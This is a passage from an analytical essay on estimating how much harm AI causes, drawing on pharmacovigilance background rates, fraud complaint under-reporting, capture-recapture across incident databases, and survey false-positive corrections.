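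A ratio above 1 is more informative, but it isn't proof either. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the method on large health databases, using outcomes that vaccines do not cause and outcomes to which researchers had added an artificial increase in risk. The method missed only 0% to 20% of the artificial increases, but most versions raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the outcomes that vaccines do not cause. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the bias but did not remove it.

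The expected number also depends on which past period is used to calculate the background rate. In *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a study of a vaccine against a common respiratory virus, Scottish researchers considered three periods because the pandemic and the COVID-19 vaccination campaign might have changed how often the illnesses occurred.

Suicides among chatbot users show how much harder this would be for AI. If ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, a round number close to the worldwide rate, there would be:

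850,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 85,000 suicides a year

That is about 1,600 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues found six cases in the AIID for 2025, and those covered only US users and included people who survived. Six is a tiny fraction of 85,000 because hardly anyone records whether a person who died had been using a chatbot, so the ratio doesn't show that chatbots prevent nearly all suicides.

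Better recording alone would not reveal a modest effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause 850 extra deaths a year. But if the true background rate were 9 per 100,000 instead of 10, the expected number of deaths would fall by 8,500, ten times as many. Vaccine researchers can reduce this problem by looking only at the weeks after a dose. Weekly chatbot users have no such window, so almost every death among them counts as a death during exposure.

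Chatbot users are not a random sample of the population either. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends finding the background rate among patients who take a drug as well as in the general population. The roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent should be compared with equally distressed people who don't use a chatbot, whose suicide rate would be far above 10 per 100,000.

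The calculation is still useful for judging individual cases. Because about 1,600 suicides a week are expected among ChatGPT's users, a person's use of it in the week they died is very weak evidence that it contributed. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the person would be much stronger evidence.

### Searching health records

Active surveillance doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a drug and sending in a report. In the Datalink's study of anaphylaxis, researchers started from 25.2 million vaccine doses given between 2009 and 2011 to a population of about 9.3 million. They searched the records for diagnostic codes and for signs that patients had received adrenaline, the emergency treatment, then read the charts and judged whether a vaccine had triggered each case. The same records contain both doses and diagnoses, so researchers can divide the number of vaccine-triggered cases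 by the number of doses to get a real rate.

Spontaneous reports and linked records work best together. In July 2021, VAERS showed a higher reporting rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine than after the mRNA vaccines, and the US regulator added a warning that month. Hanson and colleagues then studied the risk in linked health records, where they could count cases whether or not anyone had reported them.

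Linked records include only events for which someone sought medical care. Even a population of millions may produce too few cases of a very rare reaction, as with the single case after the HPV vaccine. VAERS covers the whole country and can pick up such events sooner. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend spontaneous reports for events that are rare but often caused by drugs, and health records for events that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer. Few doctors suspect the drug when a common illness follows a new prescription.

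### Publicity and the first years on the market

Reporting also changes over time, sometimes abruptly. Up to 1998, VigiBase contained one report that linked autism with the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1999 it gained 42, compared with 0.4 expected from the rest of the database. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the jump to a fraudulent study, since retracted, and the publicity that followed it. Reports of autism after other vaccines rose as well, although neither those vaccines nor the MMR vaccine causes autism.

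The evidence is mixed on whether safety warnings lead to more reports. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs about which the US regulator had issued an alert. Where possible, for 43 of the drugs, they also compared reporting after the real alert with reporting after a sham alert date five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half in the two quarters after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. When they looked only at the specific reactions named in the alerts, increases of that size over four quarters followed 17 of 61 real alerts and 33 of 61 sham ones.

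This comparison could miss an effect of the real alerts, because the sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when use and reports may have been growing quickly. Most regulatory alerts also get far less coverage than the autism scare did. The same paper lists earlier studies that found surges, including an Italian one in which reports increased after three of four warnings. Together, these findings suggest that publicity can multiply reports of a particular reaction, but that an ordinary warning often has little visible effect.

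Changes in reporting rules can also raise the number of reports. German reports about ADHD drugs increased between 2017 and 2018, and *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* names as the likely cause European legislation that required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions.

A related but disputed claim, known as the "Weber effect", is that reports peak about two years after a drug's launch and then decline. Textbooks still cite it as a reason to distrust trends. It comes from J. C. P. Weber's 1984 study of seven anti-inflammatory drugs in the UK, but Weber wrote that the decline came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which alone could have produced the peak.

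Later data mostly do not fit the pattern. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs approved in the US between 2006 and 2010. On average, reports rose for about three quarters and then levelled off. Six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline showed one. Four of the paper's five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., as did four of the five behind the study of alerts, but independent researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) found that none of 15 cancer drugs matched the classic curve. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the curve in European reports for one of three drugs for a muscle-wasting disease.

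The number of reports alone doesn't show how the reporting rate is changing, because use of a drug changes too. Hoffman and colleagues had no sales figures, so when a count stayed level, use could have grown while the reporting rate fell. Arora and colleagues estimated reports per thousand units sold for seven of their 15 drugs. In the second year, this rate fell for five of the seven, even though the number of reports had risen for most of the 15. After that, the rates for the seven drugs showed no common trend.

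*Underwriting the Agent Economy* guesses that people report a smaller share of AI failures as they become more familiar with AI. That may be true, but drug reporting offers no standard curve for correcting this. Anyone who wants to adjust AI incident counts for it would have to measure the decline in reporting.

### What carries over to AI

Drug safety methods depend on information that AI incident databases mostly lack, including which product was involved. A doctor who reports a reaction can usually name the drug, but the victim of a deepfake scam rarely knows which tool made the video. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming it. Without reliable product names, analysts cannot fill in the rows of a disproportionality table.

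The OECD monitor's roughly 19,500 entries would be enough for such an analysis, since Cutroneo and colleagues consider a database of 500 reports small but usable. But the ratio would also reflect what journalists choose to cover and what contributors choose to submit. For example, the run of Croatian deepfakes in the AIID would look like a signal about Croatia. Large numbers of deepfake fraud entries could also mask rarer harms, as reports about statins masked a signal for venlafaxine. The method would be more useful for complaints to a regulator that recorded the product and the type of harm in a standard form. An unusual share of self-harm complaints about one chatbot would be a good reason to investigate it, but not to call it more dangerous than its rivals.

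Exposure to AI is also harder to measure than exposure to a vaccine. Vaccine manufacturers know how many doses they have distributed, and health records show who received them. AI companies have comparable figures on users and conversations but publish few of them, and health records don't show which patients use chatbots. Even if researchers found every suicide attempt in a region by searching medical records, they couldn't separate the patients who used chatbots from those who didn't.

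Even people whose job includes recognising drug side effects report only a small fraction of them. Their reasons for not reporting apply more strongly to AI harms. A nurse who is unsure whether a drug caused a rash can at least check its list of known reactions and find the reporting form, whereas a rejected loan applicant may not know that a model was involved or where to complain. Voluntary reporting of such harms probably doesn't reach even the 6% that is typical for drugs. However, the figures for military vaccinations suggest that a duty to report can raise reporting rates substantially.

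Most AI harms also lack an agreed case definition. For Guillain-Barré syndrome and anaphylaxis, researchers use criteria from the Brighton Collaboration, an international group, to grade how certain a diagnosis is. In *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine*, 28 of 42 reports of possible Guillain-Barré syndrome were excluded because they either lacked enough information or did not fit the definition. No equivalent test exists for emotional dependence on a chatbot, or for deciding whether a chatbot's replies contributed to a suicide. The four-part question that Mengesha and colleagues propose would define what to count, but not how much evidence each case needs.

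Self-driving cars come closest to meeting all these conditions. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check press-based counts against California's mandatory crash reports, much as Miller and colleagues checked VAERS against the Datalink.

The advice on matching sources to events is probably the most useful to borrow for other AI systems. Some harms hardly ever happen without AI, such as a realistic fake nude video of a schoolchild or an invented diagnosis in an automated transcript. For these, even a few well-documented reports can reveal a new danger, just as they can for a rare drug reaction. Suicide, fraud and unfair refusals of credit were common before AI, so no number of reports can show how much AI has added to them.

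## Can the unreported share be estimated?

Researchers could measure how many vaccine reactions go unreported because health records gave them a second, nearly complete count. Almost no AI harm has such a count, so estimating a total requires either applying a reporting fraction from elsewhere or inferring the number of missing cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists.

### From 4,400 complaints to a million victims

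Investment fraud is a good test of the first method because the FBI runs a national complaint system, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and its report on 2025 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The centre received more than 22,000 complaints that referred to AI that year, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. About 73,000 of all that year's complaints concerned investment fraud, and Mengesha and colleagues report that roughly 4,400 of these mentioned AI. Far fewer cases appear in the news. The same researchers used a language model to search the AIID for deepfake investment scams and found 21 entries for 2025.

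To allow for victims who never complain, they used a figure from Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* Anderson, a former economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), analysed surveys that the agency sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In these surveys, 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If the same share of AI fraud victims complain, then:

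victims = complaints ÷ reporting fraction = complaints ÷ 0.048 ≈ complaints × 20.8

Multiplying the 4,400 complaints by this factor, rounded to 20, gives 88,000 victims. Mengesha and colleagues estimate 1.24 million because they start from about 62,000 complaints about "pig butchering", a cryptocurrency scam in which the fraudster slowly wins the victim's trust. The FBI associates this scam with AI-generated media, but the researchers say they cannot tell how many of the 62,000 cases involved deepfakes, and they rate their confidence as low.

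The choice of starting number therefore changes the answer by a factor of 14, even before adjusting for under-reporting. The 4,400 is probably too low, since a victim may never realise that the face on a video call was synthetic, and the FBI says its AI figures could be understated. But a complaint can also mention AI when AI played no part in the fraud, such as when a scammer promises profits from an AI trading program that doesn't exist. Dividing by a reporting fraction multiplies these errors too. If 400 of the 4,400 complaints were wrongly attributed to AI, the factor of 20 would add 8,000 false cases to the estimate.

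### Whose reporting fraction?

The 4.8% is an average over frauds with very different complaint rates. About 20% of people who fell for a debt-relief scam complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Estimating the number of victims from complaints therefore means multiplying by about 5 for debt-relief scams and by more than 100 for weight-loss products. Anderson found little change in complaint rates between the three surveys, which is some reason to trust an old fraction for the same frauds but little reason to apply it to others, such as cryptocurrency scams.

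The 4.8% also includes complaints to bodies other than the FBI. Just over 2% of victims complained to a Better Business Bureau, 1.5% to the local police or a local consumer agency, and fewer than 1% to a state authority or any federal agency. Unless other bodies pass their complaints on, the last figure is the closest match for complaints to the FBI, and using it would raise the factor from 20 to more than 100.

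The size of the loss probably has the opposite effect. Half the victims in the 2017 survey who gave a figure had lost $100 or less, and three quarters had lost $250 or less, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). The average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints for 2025 was about $118,000. A few very large losses raise that average, but most investment fraud victims must still have had much more reason to complain than someone who lost $100 on diet pills, though some may have been too ashamed to do so.

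The table shows how the number of victims in 2025 depends on both choices.

| Assumed reporting fraction | From 4,400 complaints that mention AI | From 62,000 "pig butchering" complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (factor of 5) | 22,000 | 310,000 |
| 5% (factor of 20) | 88,000 | 1.24 million |
| 1% (factor of 100) | 440,000 | 6.2 million |

The largest estimate is about 280 times the smallest, although every fraction in the table comes from the same set of surveys.

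### Matching complaints to known victims

A better way to measure a reporting fraction is to start with people known to be victims and check which of them complained. The economist Devesh Raval did this at the FTC, using nine cases the agency had brought against fraudulent companies. Raval treated all the customers named in the companies' records as victims, then looked for them in Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints from the FTC, Better Business Bureaus and other bodies. Unlike a survey, this method doesn't depend on victims remembering or admitting what happened.

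According to the FTC's summary, an average of 2.0% of victims complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. These fractions are similar to Anderson's and support the idea that people report larger losses more often. But nobody has measured the reporting fraction for the losses that matter most here. All nine cases had average losses below $10,000, whereas the FTC told a congressional hearing that people who reported investment scams in 2025 had lost more than $10,000 on average.

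The fraction reported also depends on who the victims are. *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?* (Raval, 2016) compared complaints with victim lists from four cases and found far fewer complaints from heavily Black and heavily Hispanic areas than from other areas with similar numbers of victims, and far more from areas with many college graduates.

The victim lists show that victims in heavily Black areas are less likely to complain, but raw complaint figures can suggest the opposite. When Raval compared all complaints per head, holding other local characteristics constant, areas where more than 75% of residents were Black had a complaint rate 25% higher than areas where at most 5% were. Since a smaller share of victims complain in heavily Black areas, fraud must be more common there by a good deal more than 25%.

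*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) used the nine cases to correct for these differences. It multiplied each area's fraud complaints by the number of victims per complaint predicted from the area's demographics, which gave an implied rate of victimisation. After the correction, fraud was much more common in heavily Black areas than elsewhere, but about equally common in areas with many and few graduates, even though areas with many graduates complained far more. Multiplying every area's complaints by a single national factor of 20 would have kept the false impression that graduates were more often victims.

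The weights only help if the nine cases resemble other frauds. Raval describes the steps a victim must complete before complaining, beginning with recognising the fraud. A customer of a fake psychic may never recognise it, and someone who loses money in a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of ability. Victims must then find out where to complain and decide that it is worth their time. Some get a refund from the company and stop there. Most victims of cryptocurrency scams presumably realise that their money has gone, but there is rarely a real company to refund it, so recognition and refunds could affect complaint rates differently than in the nine cases.

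### $31 billion or $196 billion

The FTC has shown how much its own estimates depend on the unmeasured fraction. For 2024, Consumer Sentinel held reports of $154 million in losses from people who had each lost less than $1,000, and $12.6 billion from people who had lost more. Dividing by Raval's fractions gives:

($0.154 billion ÷ 0.02) + ($12.6 billion ÷ 0.067) ≈ $196 billion

The agency then repeated the calculation, assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, and the total fell to $31.3 billion. For people aged 60 and over, the estimate was $81.5 billion under the first assumption and $10.1 billion under the second.

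We can work backwards from the two totals to see why they are so far apart. They imply that about $11.8 billion of the reported losses came from people who had lost at least $10,000. Losses below $10,000 come to about $19.5 billion after the correction, whichever assumption is used. Everything else depends on what share of the large losses people report, and the FTC calculated only the first and last rows of this table:

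| Assumed share of large losses reported | Estimated total fraud losses, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | $196 billion |
| 25% | about $67 billion |
| 50% | about $43 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

The 100% assumption is certainly too high, and the FTC calls the result very conservative. But it would be just as arbitrary to assume that people who lose their life savings are no more likely to report it than people who lose $2,000.

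These totals also help check the million-victim estimate. People who complained to the FBI about pig butchering in 2024 had lost $5.8 billion. If there were 20 victims for every complaint, with the same average loss, the total would be $116 billion. That is nearly four times the FTC's lower estimate for all fraud that year, and almost as much as the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) gives for scams of every kind, which is at least $119 billion. Either there are far fewer than 20 victims per complaint, or the victims who don't complain have lost much less.

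Anywhere from several thousand to around a million Americans could have lost money to AI-assisted investment fraud in 2025. The low end would be right if most victims of large frauds file complaints and usually notice when AI is involved. The high end requires that most cryptocurrency investment scams involve AI and that most victims don't report them. The evidence doesn't make a figure in between, such as 88,000, any more likely than 30,000 or 300,000.

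Complaints about pig butchering rose by nearly half, from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. Multiplying both counts by 20 does not change that percentage increase.

### Estimating from overlap

Capture-recapture can estimate the unreported share without borrowing a reporting rate from other harms. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake.

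Two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that N harms occurred, and that one list contains A of them and another contains B. If a harm's presence on one list has no bearing on its chance of being on the other, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should equal the share of all harms that appear on the first:

overlap ÷ B = A ÷ N

Rearranging gives:

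N = (A × B) ÷ overlap

If the first list has 300 harms, the second has 200 and 60 are on both, the estimated total is 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different harms, so about 560 appear on neither.

For this to work, both lists must cover the same kind of harm in the same place and period. Entries that could never qualify for the other list make the estimate too high. If the first list also contained 100 near misses that the second list excluded, A would rise to 400 but the overlap would not change, and the formula would give 1,333. Anyone comparing the AIID with the OECD monitor's incidents would have to remove the AIID's near misses first.

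The estimate also depends on recognising when entries in the two lists describe the same event. If 20 of the 60 matches were missed because the lists used different dates or headlines, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. If 20 pairs of separate events were wrongly matched instead, it would fall to 750. Duplicates and false reports would also cause errors.

The hardest requirement to meet is independence. Harms must not differ in ways that make some likely to reach both lists and others likely to reach neither. Fish that avoid nets cause the same problem because they are missing from both catches.

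### When both lists read the same news

Suppose 2,000 harms occur, of which 500 are newsworthy, and each list independently includes half of the newsworthy harms and none of the others.

| | Newsworthy harms | Other harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| On the first list | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| On the second list | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| On both lists | 125 | 0 | 125 |
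| On neither list | 125 | 1,500 | 1,625 |

The formula gives 250 × 250 ÷ 125 = 500, which is the number of newsworthy harms but only a quarter of the true total. The two lists together contain 375 harms, so an analyst would conclude that they cover 75% of all cases when they cover 19%. Larger lists would not correct the error. If each list included 90% of the newsworthy harms, the estimate would still be 500, and the analyst would have more confidence in it.

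This can happen even if the lists catch a few of the other harms. If each list caught 2% of them, both lists would grow to 280 entries, the overlap would stay at about 126, and the estimate would rise only to about 620.

AI incident databases are likely to err in this direction. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources. Jiao and colleagues note that these two databases and AIAAIC rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

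Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition show how misleading the result could be. For 2024, a language model found six matching entries in the AIID, and the American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases. If both of its cases are among the six entries, the formula gives 6 × 2 ÷ 2 = 6, which would mean that the AIID had missed nothing. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that these sources contain only cases that reached the courts or the press. If the police arrested someone and soon released them without mentioning facial recognition, the case would be on neither list. Seven US federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023, and state and local police, who do most of this work, do not publish a full count.

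Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This would happen if one database concentrated on events that another had missed, because the overlap would then be too small. Volunteers who search particular countries or languages may cause some of this, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the opposite effect of databases relying on the same news.

### A real test: deaths at the hands of police

The US government has used capture-recapture to check its records of people killed by police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics collected reports of arrest-related deaths, and the FBI separately collected homicide reports from police departments. In *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment* (2015), a study for the bureau, Banks, Couzens and colleagues matched the two lists for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. They estimated that police killed an average of about 928 people a year. Each list contained slightly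 less than half of these deaths, and about 28% were on neither.

This result was valuable because it showed that official figures were missing at least half of the deaths. But the estimate was probably too low. Kristian Lum and Patrick Ball, statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued that a killing missing from one list was more likely than average to be missing from the other. A police department that does not report a death to one federal programme may well not report it to the other. The *Guardian* newspaper later counted more than 1,100 people killed by police in 2015. The years and definitions differ, so the comparison is not exact, but the newspaper's count was higher than the estimate, as Lum and Ball expected.

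Police killings are also easier to count than most AI harms. A death leaves a body, a death certificate and usually a local news story, and police involvement is rarely in doubt. Even so, two official lists missed more than a quarter of the deaths by the method's estimate, and the true share is probably higher.

Statisticians can reduce the problem by making separate estimates for groups of similar harms, such as fatal and non-fatal cases, and adding them up. In the example of 2,000 harms, this would reveal that the lists contained no information about the 1,500 obscure ones, but it would not estimate how many there were. Statisticians can also add a third list, which lets them test whether two of the lists overlap more than chance would predict. A third list helps much less if it depends on the same newspapers, as AIAAIC largely does.

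### What overlap could show about AI incidents

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on the method but do not use it. Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the necessary work by matching entries across three databases, but they did so to compare incidents with companies' financial filings. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. They merged the OECD monitor's duplicates of these incidents, and the monitor supplied the other 6,129.

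An estimate would depend almost entirely on how many of the 2,872 were also in the OECD monitor. The formula would give about 11,700 incidents since 2016 if 2,000 were, and about 38,000 if 500 were. Matching errors could easily move the overlap within this range, because news stories often describe the same event differently and language models sorted the records. If the software missed half of the true matches, the estimate would double.

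The result would mainly estimate how many AI incidents are newsworthy enough for these databases to find. That would help someone running a database learn how many published cases it was missing. The result could serve only as a rough minimum for all AI harm, and only after someone had removed false entries and checked the matches. The databases cannot supply an upper limit, because harms that never become public affect neither the lists nor their overlap.

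Lists that find cases in different ways would make a better pair. For AI-assisted fraud, one list could be complaints to the FBI and the other customers' reports to their banks. Anderson found that about 12% of fraud victims complained to a bank, card company or other payment service, more than four times the share who complained to any government body. Banks can also record cases that don't interest journalists. The two lists would still not be fully independent. Someone who complains to one organisation may be more likely to complain to another, and a bank that advises customers to contact the FBI would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

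## How far can surveys of AI harm be trusted?

Surveys can find fraud victims who told nobody and teenagers whose fake photographs no journalist heard about. But researchers have to take people's word for what happened, when it happened and whether AI was involved.

### What "encountered" covers

The British survey in which 67% reported AI-related harm had a good sample by the standards of the field. NatCen, the research organisation that carried out the fieldwork in October and November 2024, reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that it invited 5,650 members of a standing panel and that 3,513 of them (62%) took part, including 222 by telephone. NatCen recruits the panel from studies that select people at random, so it is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

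The survey question is a bigger problem than the sample. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner, the Alan Turing Institute, asked about four kinds of online harm. False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or videos (58%), and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). Their report uses "experienced", "encountered" and "exposure" interchangeably for the answers. Someone who deleted a scam email or came across a fake video of a celebrity therefore counts the same as someone who lost their savings. The published results give no recall period, so the encounters could date from any time.

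The institutes asked about harms that "may have been AI-generated", but people tend to drop the "may" when they quote the result. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) said that two thirds of the public had encountered some form of "AI-related harm".

A narrower question gives a much lower figure. Five months before the British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,403 UK adults whether they had personally encountered a deepfake that impersonated someone they knew to commit fraud, such as a cloned voice of a relative asking for money. Only 9% said yes, even counting failed attempts, compared with the 58% in the British survey who reported fraud that may have involved AI. The samples also differ, since its participants came from Prolific, a website where people take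 part in studies for payment. But most of the gap probably comes from the wording, because AI may have had some part in almost any modern scam.

Some surveys ask respondents about harm to themselves, which is closer to counting victims. Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked teenagers about fake nude images of themselves for its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) covers the same harm using household surveys in 11 countries. In the United States, the American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* covers people whose insurer or doctor had refused them a treatment.

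A commercial example is *Is the internet starting to feel less human?*, a report on bots and deepfakes by the British research firm Public First. Tools for Humanity, which sells technology for proving that an internet user is human, commissioned the report, according to Stanton (2026) in *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*. The company benefits if the public thinks fakes are everywhere.

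| Survey | Respondents | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK adults, probability panel | Experience of four online harms that may have been AI-generated | None given | 67% at least a few times |
| Public First (commercial) | UK adults | Encounters with bots, synthetic media or deepfakes | Past year | 55% |
| Thorn | 657 US teenagers aged 13–17, opt-in panel | Whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them | Ever | 4% |
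| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 per country, household survey | Manipulation of their images into sexually explicit deepfakes | Past year | Up to 1 in 25, depending on the country |
| American Foundation for the Blind | Disabled and nondisabled people refused a treatment | Whether they suspected that AI was involved | Past two years | 47% of disabled and 35% of nondisabled people |

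UNICEF combined its national percentages with population figures and estimates of internet use to reach a total of at least 1.2 million children in a year. In a country where the rate is 1 in 25, the estimate comes from about 40 children who said yes. If that country has 10 million internet users aged 12 to 17, each yes adds 10,000 children to the estimate, even if the child answered by mistake.

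### Why surveys overcount rare harms

Suppose an AI system has harmed 0.1% of a population, and a survey reaches 10,000 people. Ten of them are victims, and all ten say so. If 1% of the other 9,990 wrongly say they were harmed, they add about 100 false reports. The survey then counts about 110 victims, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate.

False denials can't balance this out, because only the ten people who were harmed could make them. Even if all ten denied it, the survey would still report ten times the true rate. The same 1% error hardly matters for a common experience. If half the population had received an AI-written scam message, the error would raise the result from 50% to 50.5%.

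A dispute over guns is the classic example. In the early 1990s, the American criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed about 5,000 adults by telephone, and slightly more than 1% said they had used a gun in self-defence in the past year. Scaled up to the whole country, that is about 2.5 million uses a year. David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, argued in 1997 that false positives could account for most of that estimate.

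Hemenway checked the estimate against other statistics. The estimate implied that Americans had used guns to defend themselves in about 845,000 burglaries a year. But crime surveys showed only about 1.3 million burglaries in which someone was certainly at home, and 42% of households owned a gun. That leaves about 550,000 burglaries in which residents could have used a gun, and in most of those the residents were asleep.

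Kleck and Gertz reasonably objected that people may hide a defensive gun use because they were carrying the gun illegally. Some surely did, but as with the ten silent victims above, too few people really used a gun defensively for their silence to offset even a small error rate among everyone else.

The US government's crime survey gave a figure closer to 100,000 defensive gun uses a year. It asks about self-protection only after a respondent has reported a crime, so most people never get the chance to give a false yes. However, it misses anyone who used a gun in self-defense but did not describe the event as a crime. A survey about AI fraud could work the same way, by first asking whether the respondent had lost money to a scam and only then how the scammer had operated.

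Hemenway also thought that some people liked to present themselves as having fought off a criminal. Hardly anyone would want to be the subject of a fake nude image, so false positives of that kind are probably rarer in Thorn's survey. Some fraud victims, however, may come to believe that AI was involved because it is less embarrassing to have fallen for a perfect copy of a daughter's voice than for a badly spelled email.

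### Correcting the figure

If researchers know how often people answer wrongly, they can correct the result:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real victims who say yes, and specificity is the share of everyone else who correctly say no. In the example, the observed share is 1.1%, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 99%, so the formula gives (0.011 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.1%. That is the right answer, but it depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly:

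| Assumed specificity | Corrected share, if 1.1% say yes |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 0.1% |
| 98.9% | 0% |
| 98.5% | −0.4% |

Changing the assumed specificity by one percentage point can change the estimate from one person in 100 to nobody. The result in the last row is impossible, and would show a researcher only that the assumed specificity was wrong. Sensitivity matters less. If only half the victims admitted being harmed, the corrected share at 99% specificity would double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

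Chance adds further uncertainty. In a sample of 1,000, a result of 1.1% is 11 people, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. After correcting for 99% specificity, the share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8%.

Survey researchers seldom know the specificity of their questions. Sippy and colleagues estimated it for one kind of question, using a method from research on fake news in the 2016 US election. They asked people whether they had come across each of six political deepfakes that had circulated in Britain, such as an audio clip of Keir Starmer swearing at staff. They also asked about five that they had made up, including an image of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, shaking hands with Jeffrey Epstein. On average, 9.1% of people recalled each real deepfake, and 3.5% recalled each invented one.

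Subtracting the share of respondents who claimed to have seen invented deepfakes from the share who claimed to have seen real ones gives the study's estimate of true exposure, 5.7% after rounding. The formula gives almost the same answer if specificity is 96.5% and everyone who saw a deepfake remembers it. By this measure, nearly four in ten of the people who claimed to have seen a real deepfake had not. The true proportion could be higher, because some respondents may have read about a real clip in a newspaper without hearing it, which could not have happened with the invented ones.

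The 3.5% error rate may not apply to other surveys. People can easily mistake a half-remembered headline for a real one, but they are less likely to be confused about whether someone has made fake nudes of them. No one has measured the error rate for that question, though, and the result depends heavily on it. If 3.5% of teenagers who were not victims had said yes, the true figure behind Thorn's 4% would be about 0.5%. With an error rate of 1%, it would be about 3%. If half the real victims had also said no, it would be about 6%.

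In any country where about 1% of children said yes, a 1% false-positive rate could account for every case. UNICEF's "at least 1.2 million" is therefore not a firm minimum. It would be one if victims who said nothing outnumbered children who wrongly said yes, which is possible but unproven.

The British survey's estimates for common harms are much less sensitive to such errors. If 3% of people who had never come across AI-generated false information said that they had, correcting for this would lower the 61% figure only to about 60%. The main weakness of that figure is that people can come across false information without being harmed by it.

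### Wrong dates

People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were. Survey researchers call this telescoping, and it inflates any estimate of harm in the past year. Suppose 1% of children are victims of a deepfake each year, and a fifth of the previous year's victims think it happened within the last 12 months. The survey will then find a rate of 1.2%.

The error is larger when a harm is declining. If the rate had just fallen from 2% to 1%, last year's victims would add 0.4 percentage points to the survey's estimate, making it 1.4%. Some of the improvement would not show up until the following year. The US crime survey reduces the problem by interviewing the same households every six months, which gives people a fixed point for dating events.

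Asking whether something has ever happened avoids telescoping, but the answers cannot give a yearly rate. They may also include events from before the technology existed in its present form. Sippy and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in which 11.3% said that someone had created a deepfake or digitally altered image of them without consent. That is nearly three times Thorn's figure, even though convincing fakes were much harder to make in 2019. The 2019 respondents were older on average, so there were more years in which it could have happened to them. The words "digitally altered" also cover ordinary photo editing, which may explain much of the difference.

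Forgetting can also lower a survey's estimate. People can easily forget a failed scam call within a few weeks, but few would forget losing their savings, so a long recall period captures serious harms better than minor ones.

### Careless and artificial respondents

Most online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer and usually receive a small reward. Sippy and colleagues paid £1.05 for a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. Someone who wants the money and doesn't care about the answers may click at random, which on a yes-or-no question means saying yes half the time. If 2% of a panel did this, they would add about one percentage point to the measured rate of any rare harm, equal to a quarter of Thorn's 4%.

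Careless or joking answers can be much more common than 2%. When the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes, although the true share is practically zero. Probability panels have fewer such respondents, partly because people cannot join them just to collect rewards.

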